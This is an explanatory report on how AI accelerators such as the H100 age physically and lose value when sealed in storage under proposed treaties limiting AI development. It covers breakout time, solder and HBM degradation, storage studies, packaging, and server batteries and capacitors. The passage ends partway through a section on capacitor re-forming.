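# Physical ageing and obsolescence of AI accelerators in long-term storage

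## Sealed chip stockpiles and why their ageing matters

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a computer chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Accelerators typically do this work tens to thousands of times faster than ordinary processors, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. The largest models need many thousands of accelerators at once, and only a few companies can make these chips. Proposals for an international agreement to limit AI development therefore rely largely on controlling them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such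 proposals and, using data from the research group Epoch AI, puts the number of frontier AI chips in the world at 20.2 million.

An agreement of this kind could leave part of that stock with no permitted use. The parties could destroy those chips, keep them running under monitoring, or store them without power behind seals and cameras. The last option, a sealed stockpile, lets the parties return the chips to use or destroy them later. Some parts of a stored chip deteriorate even without power, and each new generation of accelerators makes older ones less attractive to own. These changes involve several kinds of loss, which proceed at different speeds and should be assessed separately. If the losses came fast enough, a sealed stockpile might after some years be almost as safe as a destroyed one.

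### What an accelerator consists of

The processor die, which does the calculations, is a thin rectangle of silicon, about three centimetres across in the H100, with tens of billions of transistors. Several stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory. HBM holds data only while it has power, so a chip in storage retains nothing of the model it last ran. The die and the memory stacks share a silicon base with very fine wiring, and a larger substrate underneath brings in electricity and signals. These parts form the package, which people in the industry usually call "a chip".

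Solder or a connector joins the package to a circuit board, which also carries voltage regulators, capacitors and a small flash memory with the firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip. The package and board together form a module. A server typically holds eight H100 modules, along with ordinary processors, disks, network cards, power supplies and fans or liquid-cooled plates. Servers stand in racks, and in some newer designs the whole rack works as one machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, links 72 accelerators in one liquid-cooled rack. The building has to deliver the electricity and remove the heat. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power needed by a facility with the capacity of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, or roughly one kilowatt per chip.

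A stockpile might hold loose modules, complete servers or whole racks. Loose modules take up little room and leave out most of the parts with short lives, such as fans and pumps, but they can't compute anything until they have servers, a network and a building. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites around 4 months for the fastest completed construction of a frontier data centre and 12 months for the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one. An owner of loose modules with nowhere to install them would face a similar wait. Racks left in place in their data centre avoid that wait, but they bring far more kinds of parts into storage, and the failure of a cheap part can keep an expensive one from starting. The restart delay, meaning the time needed to unseal, repair, install, connect and test stored chips before they do useful work, therefore depends partly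 on which form of storage the parties choose at the start.

### Why an agreement would leave chips idle

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty measures training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. It prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It also requires any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, about 989 trillion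 16-bit operations per second.

These limits would rule out much of the work companies bought their chips to do. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running in a faster 8-bit format at half their rated speed, would take two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours. It would then have almost no lawful training left to do. The draft would still allow it to serve existing models to users, so the size of the surplus would depend on how much of the freed capacity inference could use.

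The other reason is that the same accelerator can run a permitted chatbot or train a prohibited model, and inspectors have to be able to tell which. Under Article VII of the draft, if the agreement's technical body finds that current methods give too little assurance about some hardware, its owner must switch that hardware off, and inspectors or other approved means must continually verify that it stays off. Scher and colleagues expect this to matter from the start because, they write, remote monitoring probably still has security holes that an owner could exploit. Chips would therefore need either inspectors on site all the time or a shutdown until the technology matures.

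That could take years. Scher and colleagues adopt a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that secure on-chip monitoring mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and they hope that fitting these to existing chips would take one or two more. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also think that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, but one of their schemes requires states to first build special verification hardware and install it in data centres. Based on the figures in the draft's commentary, chips that would eventually return to service could sit idle for three to seven years. Chips with no work to return to could wait much longer, since Scher and colleagues want an agreement that can last for decades.

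### Destroying, running and sealing

Krueger (2026), in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, proposes destroying advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. This would prevent anyone from restarting the chips in a crisis, but also from using them for medicine or science. Scher and colleagues provide for destruction on a smaller scale, and would count even broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed.

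Most of the draft concerns permitted use. Permitted chips keep running, monitored by inspectors, cameras, and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators declare their workloads, and the technical body can rerun some of them to check whether the results match. It can also restrict the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth than inference does. Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes a similar approach. Under its pause, as Gan (2026) describes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

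Sealed chips are easier to inspect because inspectors need to establish only that nothing is running. A working accelerator draws about a kilowatt and gives off as much heat, so activity on any scale is hard to miss from inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as a reliable fallback when other monitoring leaves doubt, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility at a single point. The routine work has a precedent in nuclear safeguards, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency maintains more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras.

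The draft's power-off rule applies to "AI hardware", which it defines to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment as well as chips. The draft does not require warehouse storage, so the rule, read literally, would leave complete data centres powered off. These would be the quickest kind of stockpile to restart, at least until their parts began to fail.

### Breakout time and hedge value

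Breakout is an open or secret attempt to build prohibited AI before others can stop it, and breakout time runs from the decision to make the attempt until the builder reaches the prohibited capability. The main objection to this arrangement, which Scher and colleagues raise themselves, is that a country that still has its chips might break out so quickly that others have little time to respond. If the parties had decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, the same country might need "a decade or more" to rebuild the infrastructure, and it would have to do so conspicuously. Scher and colleagues still favour keeping the chips, because they judge that good verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough to stop a violator, and that the longer warning is not clearly worth losing everything useful that AI chips can do.

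The ten-year figure depends on the second half of that condition. A country that destroyed its chips but kept its factories could make new chips much sooner. The industry is what takes so long to recreate. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced processor dies and dominates the packaging step, that three firms produce HBM, and that the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. *If Anyone Builds It* also estimates that replicating this supply chain would take more than ten years. Its authors worked with the same institute's governance team, though, so the two figures are closer to one group's opinion than to two separate estimates.

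A sealed stockpile's breakout time is the restart delay plus the time the builder still needs for research and training. Ageing can lengthen it because repairs add to the delay and dead chips leave fewer to share the training. Gan's economic model of a pause between two powers gives a rough sense of how much warning the other side needs. In its worked example, cooperation lasts only while a country has at least about 6.9 months to answer the other's secret advance. Computing power in the model doubles every six months even during the pause, which cuts the time available from 12 months at the outset to 5.7 after two years. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact threshold should carry little weight. More weight should go to the mechanism by which computing power that a cheat can quickly bring into use shortens everyone else's warning, and sealed chips are a reserve of such power.

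The owner of a stockpile is concerned instead with its hedge value, which is what the owner gains from having stored chips available if the agreement fails or a rival cheats. Finke describes a case in which a state outside the agreement, until then far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a facility for them. Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, so that members can leave in time to stay ahead. A member with sealed chips could use those months to restart them, but their value would depend on what the newcomer has. A reserve of 100,000 H100s is decisive against a rival with 50,000 of them but hardly matters against one with a million chips that are each several times faster.

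The danger that a stockpile poses to other countries does not shrink in the same way. A reserve of 100,000 H100s running for 100 days at half its rated 16-bit speed would perform about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, some 400 times the limit in the draft treaty, whatever chips other countries own. Scher and colleagues argue similarly that the risk from hidden hardware depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so growth in the world's total stock does not reduce it. A government may therefore come to see its old reserve as nearly useless for its own security while its neighbours still have good reason to fear it.

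### Four things that can change in storage

The word "life", applied to a chip, easily hides such differences. Scher and colleagues remark that the lifecycle of AI chips is typically only a few years. But owners retire chips both because they break and because newer ones earn more, so a figure for chips in service is little guide to how soon a sealed stockpile would stop being a concern. Four quantities need to be treated separately.

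| Quantity | What it measures | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving share | The fraction of stored accelerators that work when powered up again, after any stated repairs | Physical ageing, storage conditions, spare parts |
| Market price | What a buyer would pay for the chip now | Newer chips, demand, shortages, restrictions on sale |
| Usefulness beside newer chips | What an operator gains from running the old chip when newer ones are available | Speed and efficiency of newer chips, scarcity of electricity and space |
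| Absolute computing capacity | Operations per second that the working chips can perform | The number of chips that still work |

Physical ageing reduces the first quantity and, through it, the last:

absolute capacity = chips stored × surviving share × speed of one chip

If 90 percent of 100,000 stored H100s start up, the stockpile has a capacity of 90,000 H100-equivalents. Obsolescence is the loss of price and usefulness that a chip undergoes when better chips become available, even if it works as well as before. It does not change the stockpile's capacity in H100-equivalents.

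An H100 that cost around $30,000 in mid-2025 could spend six years under seal, then start normally and perform 989 trillion operations per second, as it did when new. If the chips on sale by then did twenty times as much work with the same electricity, a dealer might offer $1,000 for the old one, and an operator short of power would leave it unplugged. Together with enough others from the same store, though, it could still carry out a prohibited training run. That run might even produce a more capable model than it would have in 2025, because better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third of the previous year's amount each year, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use.

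## Processors, high-bandwidth memory and packaging in unpowered storage

Most of the processes that wear out an accelerator in a data centre stop when the power is off. One is electromigration, which needs current because it occurs when electrons flowing through a chip's narrowest metal wires push atoms along, until a wire thins and breaks or the displaced metal touches a neighbouring wire. Transistors age because voltage creates an electric field across the insulating film in each one, which is only a few nanometres thick. The field traps charge and creates defects, so the transistor gradually switches more slowly and may eventually leak. Without voltage, this damage stops accumulating and some of the trapped charge escapes.

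Heat cycling also nearly stops in storage. Silicon expands much less than the substrate and circuit board beneath it, so the temperature change each time a job starts or ends strains the solder joints between them. After many cycles, the joints can crack. A stored chip changes temperature only with the room, which may drift by a few degrees in a day. A used chip still keeps any cracks from its earlier service.

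Slower changes in the materials continue without power. These changes concern the US nuclear weapons programme because a weapon's electronics may sit unpowered for 20 or 30 years and then have to work briefly. *Electronic Materials Aging* (2020), a study for the programme by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, attributes failures inside components largely to the movement of atoms. In assembled circuits, the main causes of failure are warped substrates, metal whiskers and growing cracks. An accelerator module, with its large package soldered to a crowded board, is vulnerable to all of these.

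### What goes on ageing without power

The plastics in an accelerator, including the filler around the dies, the substrate and the circuit board, absorb water from the air. According to *Guidelines for the Long-Term Storage of Components, Subassemblies and Devices* (2014), published by ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, the water tends to collect where plastic meets the internal structures of the part. It makes the plastic swell and weakens its adhesion, so the layers may separate (delamination). Heating the part quickly to soldering temperature then turns the water to steam, which can crack the package. Because a working chip's heat keeps it fairly dry, moisture is one of the few threats that are worse in humid storage than in service.

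Moisture also makes corrosion possible. According to *Commercial Plastic Encapsulated Microcircuits for Naval Aviation Applications* (Casasnovas and White, 1997), galvanic corrosion inside a package requires two different metals in contact, mobile ions such as chlorine or sodium, and water. The water dissolves the ions and becomes a weak electrolyte, and one of the metals then dissolves into it until a connection fails. In the older chips that Casasnovas and White examined, the usual pair was a gold wire on an aluminium pad. The dies in an accelerator connect through solder bumps instead, so they lack this pair. The connector contacts between a module and its server are more exposed. ZVEI warns of sulphur compounds, nitrogen oxides and chlorine in the air, and of gases from unsuitable packaging. Corrosion raises the resistance of a contact, which matters for a module that draws hundreds of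 watts through its connectors.

Solder joints change from within. When solder melts during manufacture, its tin reacts with the copper or nickel of the pad and forms a thin layer of a new compound. The joint needs this layer, because it holds the solder to the pad. But atoms continue to diffuse through it in the solid state, and the layer thickens. The distance that atoms diffuse grows with the square root of time:

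diffusion distance ≈ √(D × t)

D is a constant for the material at a given temperature and t is the time, so doubling the distance takes four times as long. The compound is more brittle than solder. If one metal diffuses faster than the other, it also leaves empty sites that gather into small holes called Kirkendall voids. A joint in this state may conduct normally in storage and then crack when someone drops the module or it first heats up. The process affects the solder balls under the package, the smaller bumps between the dies and their base, and the smallest joints, inside the HBM stacks.

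Tin can also grow whiskers, hair-like single crystals that JASON describes as one to five micrometres thick and up to millimetres long. Compressive stress in a tin surface pushes them out, and one that reaches a neighbouring contact causes a short circuit. On an accelerator, they threaten tin-plated leads, connector pins and the closely spaced small parts of the board more than the dies. A little lead in the tin suppresses whiskers, but most modern electronics use lead-free solder. A nickel layer under the tin helps, and a protective coating over the board slows whiskers without preventing them. JASON notes that growth may take anything from seconds to years, depending on the stresses in the individual part, so a single growth rate would mean little.

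Finally, the polymers relax. Over the years, the long molecules in a hardened adhesive or filler settle towards a more compact arrangement. The material shrinks slightly and stiffens, and stresses left over from manufacture shift and can bend the substrate. ZVEI adds that cured adhesives lose some of their grip as they turn brittle. Very dry air can also make plastics brittle, but this change is reversible, and dry storage is still much better for electronics. Batteries, flash memory and some capacitors on the same boards age differently and may fail sooner than anything described here.

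### Estimating the effect of temperature

Engineers can't wait twenty years for a test result, so they heat parts and convert the hours in the oven into years on the shelf. The usual conversion comes from the Arrhenius equation, which gives the rate of a process that heat drives:

rate = A × exp(−E<sub>a</sub> / kT)

T is the absolute temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10<sup>−5</sup> electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. E<sub>a</sub> is the activation energy, the barrier that an atom has to cross before it can move or react. A is a constant for the process, and it cancels when one compares two temperatures:

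hot rate / cold rate = exp[(E<sub>a</sub> / k) × (1/T<sub>cold</sub> − 1/T<sub>hot</sub>)]

For an energy barrier of 0.7 eV, a common assumption for electronics, the Arrhenius exponent between 25 °C and 75 °C (298 and 348 kelvins) is 3.91. Ageing at 25 °C is therefore about 50 times slower than at 75 °C, and ten years of storage equal roughly 73 days at 75 °C. These figures depend heavily on the barrier.

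| Activation energy | Slowdown from 75 °C to 25 °C | Ten years at 25 °C equal, at 75 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 eV | 268 times | 14 days |
| 0.7 eV | 50 times | 73 days |
| 0.5 eV | 16 times | 7 months |
| 0.1 eV | 1.7 times | 5.7 years |

JASON gives about 1 eV as a typical energy barrier for atoms diffusing through a solid. The barrier is much lower along the boundaries between the small crystals that make up a metal, and JASON uses 0.1 eV to illustrate it. Few atoms move along these boundaries, so their effect may be barely detectable in a high-temperature test. It can dominate at room temperature, because cooling slows this movement much less. Suppose a process with a 0.1 eV barrier causes a tenth of the damage at 75 °C and one with a 0.7 eV barrier causes the rest. At 25 °C, the low-barrier process would cause about three-quarters of the damage. Total damage would accumulate 13 times more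 slowly than at 75 °C, compared with 50 times for the 0.7 eV process alone, so ten years in storage would equal nine months at 75 °C.

The problem is worse for chips with very small features. When the crystals in a metal are 100 nanometres across, boundaries one nanometre thick take up about 6 percent of its volume. When the crystals are 10 nanometres across, the boundaries take up 42 percent. Atoms also travel a shorter distance before they cause damage. JASON therefore expects modern components to be more fragile in long storage than older ones, unless their designers have dealt with the problem.

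The error in the estimate is limited, because a heat-driven process cannot run faster at 25 °C than at 75 °C, however low its energy barrier. Ten years of storage at 25 °C should therefore do no more heat-driven damage than ten years of service at 75 °C, and probably far less. Even with a barrier of 0.1 eV, ten years of storage is equivalent to less than six years of service, which is about the length of a long service life.

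This reasoning does not cover every mechanism in the previous section. Water uptake and corrosion depend on humidity and contamination as well as heat. Corrosion may not begin for years, then start at a pinhole in a protective layer and accelerate. Cracks grow where stress and chemical reactions occur together. Whiskers grow most readily at moderate temperatures, which ZVEI puts between room temperature and 80 °C, because greater heat relieves the stress that causes them. Very cold storage is not necessarily better, because pure tin can crumble into a grey powder below about 13 °C, although the change is slow and some alloying metals hinder it.

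### High-bandwidth memory

HBM holds no data without power, so the concern in storage is physical damage to the stack. Each of the five working stacks in an 80-gigabyte H100 consists of eight thin memory dies on top of a base die. Copper connections run vertically through the silicon, and solder joints roughly 25 micrometres across link each die to the next. The solder balls between the package and the board are about twenty times wider. A polymer fills the gaps between the dies, holds them together and helps carry away heat.

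The silicon is the smallest concern because its crystal hardly changes at room temperature. The fine metal wiring on each die resembles that of the processor, with the same uncertainty about low-barrier diffusion. The small joints are harder to judge. They hold so little solder that the growing compound layer can use up all the tin, which would take far longer in a large solder ball. The reaction then stops, leaving a hard joint that may contain voids. This is not necessarily a failure, since such joints may already be partly or wholly in that state after manufacture and some months of hot service. However, it makes them less able to bend when the stack warms up again.

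The filler in an HBM stack has to stop that bending. It absorbs water from its edges inwards, and if it comes away from a die, the nearby joints have to carry strain that the filler used to share. The damage might show only after a restart, when the stack heats and cools again, so a successful power-on test is weaker evidence that HBM has survived storage than a few weeks of operation.

None of the storage studies described below included HBM, so there is no direct evidence of how it ages in storage. AMD sold the first graphics cards with HBM in 2015, so none has yet aged for fifteen or twenty years. The generation used in Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, has had barely four. The best indirect argument that HBM will survive storage is based on temperature and does not cover damage from moisture. Memory beside a busy processor commonly runs at 75 °C or more, so its joints have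 to withstand years of much faster diffusion than they would undergo in storage.

Texas Instruments' *Flip-chip BGA reliability* (2018) reports that, in the company's experience, flip-chip packages very rarely fail when baked for a long time without power, a test for diffusion and voids. These packages are similar to an accelerator's, whose processor also sits face down on solder bumps. A common version of the test lasts 1,000 hours at 150 °C. By the Arrhenius equation, that equals more than 350 years at 25 °C if the energy barrier to diffusion is 0.7 eV, but only about four months if it is 0.1 eV. The result is therefore strong evidence against failure from ordinary diffusion in storage, but weak evidence against failure from low-barrier diffusion.

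Having many stacks and joints also makes HBM more likely to fail. If each stack in a five-stack accelerator had a 99 percent chance of surviving, independently of the others, all five would survive in only 95 percent of accelerators. Spare connections in the stacks can make up for some broken ones, so a failed joint does not always disable a stack. However, a fault that hardly matters in a simple chip may matter in a package with tens of thousands of joints.

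### What the storage studies found

The largest body of published results comes from Texas Instruments, which makes mostly simple analogue and digital chips. Many customers refused chips more than two or three years old, and large numbers were recycled solely because of their age. In *Component Reliability After Long Term Storage*, Madsen (2008) examined 20 types of device stored for two to seventeen years in warehouses below 40 °C and 90 percent humidity. Engineers inspected the metal leads under microscopes, looked for corrosion inside, and ran moisture and soldering tests. They found no mechanism that would make the chips fail, and Madsen concluded that shelf life exceeds 15 years. Only one of the 20, a three-pin part, had been stored for more than about ten years, though Madsen could also draw on an earlier study of how well 15-year-old parts took solder.

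That work left out packages with solder balls, which are closer to an accelerator's. Key, Lange and Madsen (2009) tested 11 such devices, between two and ten years old, in *BGA Package Component Reliability After Long-Term Storage*. They steamed some of the parts to age them further, soldered them to test boards and found nothing unusual. They also cut through the solder balls of several devices and examined the compound layers with an electron microscope. This is the most relevant test in the series because it examines the joint itself. The five devices whose cross-sections they show were made between 2002 and 2007, so the oldest was about seven years old. The paper's figure of more than ten years is based on the solder tests of the older samples. The paper reports no electrical measurements.

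The company's larger 2020 study, *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices* by Smith, Lange and colleagues, tested 56 lots that had been stored for 10 to 21 years at less than 30 °C and 80 percent humidity. None of the 483 individual chips in the soldering test failed. If they were a random sample of such chips, the true failure rate would be below about 0.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. To assess the circuits themselves, Smith and colleagues rely mainly on qualification tests that run chips hot under voltage, which they reasonably consider harsher than unpowered storage. However, the largest device in the study had 104 contacts, while an accelerator package has thousands.

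Rochester Electronics, which buys discontinued chips and sells them for years afterwards, has run similar tests. Its *Effects of Long-Term Storage on Mechanical and Electrical Integrity* covers parts stored for up to 17 years. Deisz's *Why Date Code Restrictions Are Obsolete* summarises the company's work and reports no failures in properly stored parts up to 22 years old. In one series, engineers mounted 57 devices aged 4 to 14 years on each board and found no mechanical or electrical deterioration. In another, they compared laboratory solder tests with real assembly for parts with 8 to 240 contacts. The laboratory tests found defects in 28 or 29 percent of lots, depending on the method, but the failures were unrelated to age and the two methods often gave conflicting results for the same lots. The same kinds of parts showed no defects when four workshops soldered them to boards.

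Both companies gain from these results. Texas Instruments decided to drop its limits on storage time because of its studies, and Rochester's business is selling old stock. Deisz suggests that the contract manufacturers who insist on fresh parts also have an interest, because the rule spares them from holding stock. These interests don't make the measurements wrong, and the companies describe their methods in fair detail. But the companies chose the lots and the tests, and the parts came from their own orderly warehouses.

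Military studies are a useful check because they include badly stored parts. Casasnovas and White, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, studied whether ordinary plastic-packaged chips could be used in the Navy's F/A-18 aircraft. They collected 92 unmounted chips from at least eleven manufacturers. The chips were 16 years old on average and 28 at most, and had been stored without temperature or humidity control. Only two had corroded, both 28 years old, but 84 showed some delamination, which was about as common in the newer chips as in the older ones.

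Of the 70 chips that had a suitable electrical test, 53 passed at room temperature and 17 failed. Nine of the failures had internal wires too close together, a manufacturing fault. Casasnovas and White give these results little weight because nobody knew whether the failed chips had ever worked. The results still give a rough upper limit on failures caused by storage. If the nine are excluded, eight of the remaining 61 chips (13 percent) failed for reasons that might include storage, after an average of about 16 years in poor conditions.

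*Reliability Assessment of Electronic Components Exposed to Long-Term Non-Operating Conditions* (McCluskey, Pecht and colleagues, 1998) brings together five studies of parts and assemblies stored around the world for up to 28 years. Ordinary commercial chips survived in all five studies, but in some cases the boards had deteriorated. The board deterioration matters more for a stockpile of complete modules. *Long-term dormant storage of microelectronic components* (1979) describes a review of test data that had so many gaps and errors that the review could not identify any effect of age.

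Space engineers face this problem over shorter periods. JASON notes that satellites often take four to seven years to develop, so parts installed early wait about as long as chips stored under a treaty only until monitoring technology matures. Spacecraft fail 5 to 150 times as often during launch as in flight, which JASON takes as a reason to test for vibration. Travel by lorry is much gentler than a rocket launch, but moving thousands of heavy modules into and out of a warehouse may still do more harm than several years of undisturbed storage.

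How well this evidence applies to accelerators depends partly on whether newer chips age better or worse. Casasnovas and White assumed that they age better, because manufacturers had cleaned up their plastics and covered the metal on the die. JASON stresses that smaller features and thinner layers have the opposite effect. Both can be right, since the first point concerns corrosion and the second diffusion. JASON also thinks that reliable performance after 40 to 60 years of unmonitored storage may be unrealistic. However, it was considering weapons that must work when called upon, whereas a large stockpile could lose a tenth of its accelerators and still provide substantial computing power.

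*Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, a reliability handbook, gives a cruder estimate. It multiplies a chip's basic failure rate by 0.1 when the chip is dormant and by 0.5 when it works in an air-conditioned room, so a stored chip would fail about a fifth as often as one in a data centre. These factors are a general convention that predates accelerators, but they are a useful check on the fiftyfold slowdown from the temperature formula, which applies only to some of the ways a part can fail.

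### Why solder tests say little about mounted chips

Most of these studies test whether an old chip can still be soldered. Factories need to know this because oxide on a lead can keep solder from sticking, and dirt or oxide does not show until someone tries to make the joint. Moisture ratings are also meant for factories, and limit how long a chip may stay outside its dry bag before soldering so that trapped water does not crack the package in the oven.

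An accelerator in a stockpile has already been soldered to its board, and the joints need remaking only if a repair requires lifting the package off. The earlier concerns apply to such a repair, and a technician would bake the module dry before heating it to around 240 °C. Otherwise, the solder tests can mislead in either direction. Rochester's figure of 28 percent defective lots is no reason to fear for chips that are already mounted, and the 483 successes at Texas Instruments don't show that thousands of existing joints under one large package will last.

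The condition of those joints, the connectors and the board would be a better measure, but it is harder to turn into a general rule. ZVEI declines to give comprehensive advice for assembled boards because the part that ages first differs between designs. Soldering and curing also use up part of every component's life before storage begins. Even so, ZVEI recommends finishing assembly before storing electronics and warns against keeping bare circuit boards for several years, since their surface finish degrades. By that advice, finished modules are better to stockpile than loose packages and bare boards.

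*Long-Term Non-Operating Reliability of Electronic Products* (Pecht and Pecht, 1995) distinguishes storage, in which a system is completely inactive in a storage area, from dormancy, in which it stays installed and possibly connected but doesn't operate. Modules on warehouse shelves are in storage, while the racks in a data centre that inspectors have switched off are dormant. Installed racks are hard to seal in bags, so their condition will depend on the air in the building, and therefore on whether someone keeps the ventilation and dehumidifiers running after the computers have stopped.

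### Bags, desiccant and dry air

The standard protection for a loose part is a moisture-barrier bag. Ravimanalan (2021) tested one type for a University of Maryland master's thesis, *Assessment of Packaging Media Used in Long-Term Storage of Electronic Components*. The bag is about a tenth of a millimetre thick, with polyester on the outside, aluminium foil in the middle and polyethylene on the inside. The foil holds back water vapour, and the plastic layers allow a heat seal and keep static electricity from building up. Packers add a desiccant, usually a small pouch of clay that binds water, and a card with spots that change colour as humidity rises, then draw out the air and seal the bag.

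The international standard IEC 62435 covers planned storage of semiconductor devices for more than a year. Its part on deterioration, *Electronic components* (2017), lists corrosion, delamination, solder-ball damage and loss of stored data among the risks, and includes test methods and periodic checks. A comparable American standard, JEP160, gives three ways to keep parts dry: cabinets with controlled humidity and oxygen, vacuum bags, or bags filled with dry nitrogen or dry air at slight pressure. Recommendations for the room around the packages differ. The first two rows of the table follow Ravimanalan's summary of the standards.

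| Guidance | Temperature | Relative humidity |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62435 | 5 to 40 °C | 20 to 50 percent |
| GEIA-STD-0003A (American aerospace standard) | 17 to 25 °C | 7 to 25 percent |
| ZVEI | 15 to 40 °C | 30 to 70 percent |

No humidity level satisfies both the American standard and the German guidelines. The difference matters less when the bag is intact, because the part is exposed to the air in the bag, not the room air. The outcome then depends on how long the inside of the bag stays dry.

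No bag is perfectly tight. Water vapour passes slowly through the film and the seals, faster in hot and humid surroundings, and the desiccant binds it as it arrives. A desiccant can hold only a certain amount at a given temperature and humidity. As it approaches that limit it binds less of the incoming vapour, and the humidity in the bag begins to climb. If the film leaks evenly, the time until then is roughly:

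time = desiccant capacity / (leak rate of the film × area of the bag)

The manufacturer of Ravimanalan's bags says the film lets in at most 4.7 milligrams of water per square metre per day. At that rate, a bag with a tenth of a square metre of film would let in about 0.17 grams a year, and a desiccant pouch that holds 3 grams of water would last about 17 years. If the film leaked ten times as fast, the pouch would last less than two years. A poor seal or a small puncture would make the pouch fill sooner than either estimate.

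These differences help explain why published lifetimes vary so much. Madsen found that a standard bag keeps its contents dry enough for 32 months, and a bag designed for long storage for more than five years. Smith and colleagues later reported desiccant that was still active after more than 15 years, and none of their indicator cards had changed colour when they opened the bags. These lifetimes are for the packaging, and the chips don't fail when the desiccant is full. The chips can go into a new bag with fresh desiccant, as long as this happens before moisture damages them.

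Ravimanalan criticises the standards for giving no schedule for such replacements. JEP160 does recommend storing spare parts of the same kind with the rest and examining them at intervals, for instance by cutting through a joint to measure how much the compound layer has grown. HBM has no long storage record, but a few hundred modules set aside for such tests could provide evidence of how it ages while the rest of the stockpile stayed sealed.

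## Batteries, capacitors, cooling parts and flash memory

The server parts with the shortest storage lives are mostly cheap ones outside the accelerator package. Batteries keep reacting chemically when not in use, some capacitors deteriorate unless they occasionally receive voltage, and solid-state drives store data as electric charge that slowly leaks away. Technicians can usually replace these parts when they fail.

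A modern rack contains many of these parts. According to Lenovo Press, each tray in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 holds four accelerators and two CPUs, so the rack's 72 accelerators fill 18 trays. Each tray can also hold eight solid-state drives for data and one for the operating system, for up to 162 drives per rack. Six or eight power shelves supply the electricity, and the cooling uses both liquid and air.

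### Batteries

A lithium coin cell on a server's main board keeps the clock running while the machine has no power. On some boards it also preserves the start-up settings. ZVEI gives cells of this chemistry a shelf life of 8 to 15 years, but a cell in a stored server may not last that long, because the clock draws a small current from it all the time. The time until the cell is empty is:

time = capacity of the cell / current drawn

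The coin cell in a typical server holds about 220 milliampere-hours. A current of one microampere uses 8.76 milliampere-hours a year, so the cell would last 25 years at that rate, but only five years at five microamperes. Removing the cell prevents the drain. A server with an empty cell normally still starts, but with default settings and the wrong date, which can make it reject valid security certificates. A new cell costs about a dollar.

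Some racks also contain lithium-ion batteries that take over briefly when the power supply falters. According to Digital Today, the Open Rack V3 standard provides a separate shelf for them because AI racks now draw so much power that the building's own backup system has trouble handling momentary fluctuations.

Lithium-ion cells lose capacity over the years even when unused, a process called calendar ageing. The electrolyte reacts slowly with the electrodes, and the products trap lithium that the cell needs to store charge. Heat and a high state of charge speed up this reaction. The cell also discharges itself, and ZVEI notes that a pack's protection circuit can drain it even when the pack is disconnected. Recharging replaces the lost charge but not the lost capacity. If the voltage falls too far, copper inside the cell can dissolve and later cause a short circuit.

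A pack in storage ages faster when full and risks running flat when nearly empty, so the charge level is a compromise. Analog Devices' *Smart Battery Backup for Uninterrupted Energy Part 3* recommends keeping packs of this kind between 20 and 80 percent charged. According to ZVEI's guidelines, lithium-ion systems last up to six years and should be recharged every 12 months and stored at 10 to 25 °C. Lead batteries, which many buildings use for backup, last only one or two years by the same guidelines.

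Recharging the battery packs every year would be awkward inside a sealed rack, so the custodian could remove them before sealing and either charge them elsewhere or scrap them and buy new ones before a restart. ZVEI prefers buying new to storing spares. Removing the packs also takes a fire risk away from the accelerators. Open Compute Project's *Battery Backup Unit (BBU) Replacement*, a guide for an older rack, calls for daily inspection of places where batteries are stored. A rack can generally run without battery backup if its controls permit it, but a brief power fault might then interrupt a training run.

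### Capacitors in power supplies and drives

A server's power supply uses aluminium electrolytic capacitors to smooth the direct current it produces from the building's alternating current. In each capacitor, a very thin oxide layer insulates aluminium foil from a liquid electrolyte. During storage, ions from the electrolyte move into the oxide and create electrical defects. These defects let more current than usual leak through the oxide when the voltage returns.

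The leakage current also repairs the oxide through an electrochemical reaction, and ZVEI expects the current to drop to its normal level after several hours. The risk is greatest at the start, when a large leakage current can heat the capacitor and produce enough gas to open its safety vent. Re-forming makes the same repair while limiting the current. Nippon Chemi-Con's *Precautions and Guidelines (Aluminum Electrolytic Capacitors)* recommends applying the rated voltage through a resistor of about 1,000 ohms. For a 400-volt capacitor, the resistor would limit the current to about 0.4 amperes even if the capacitor did not insulate at all.

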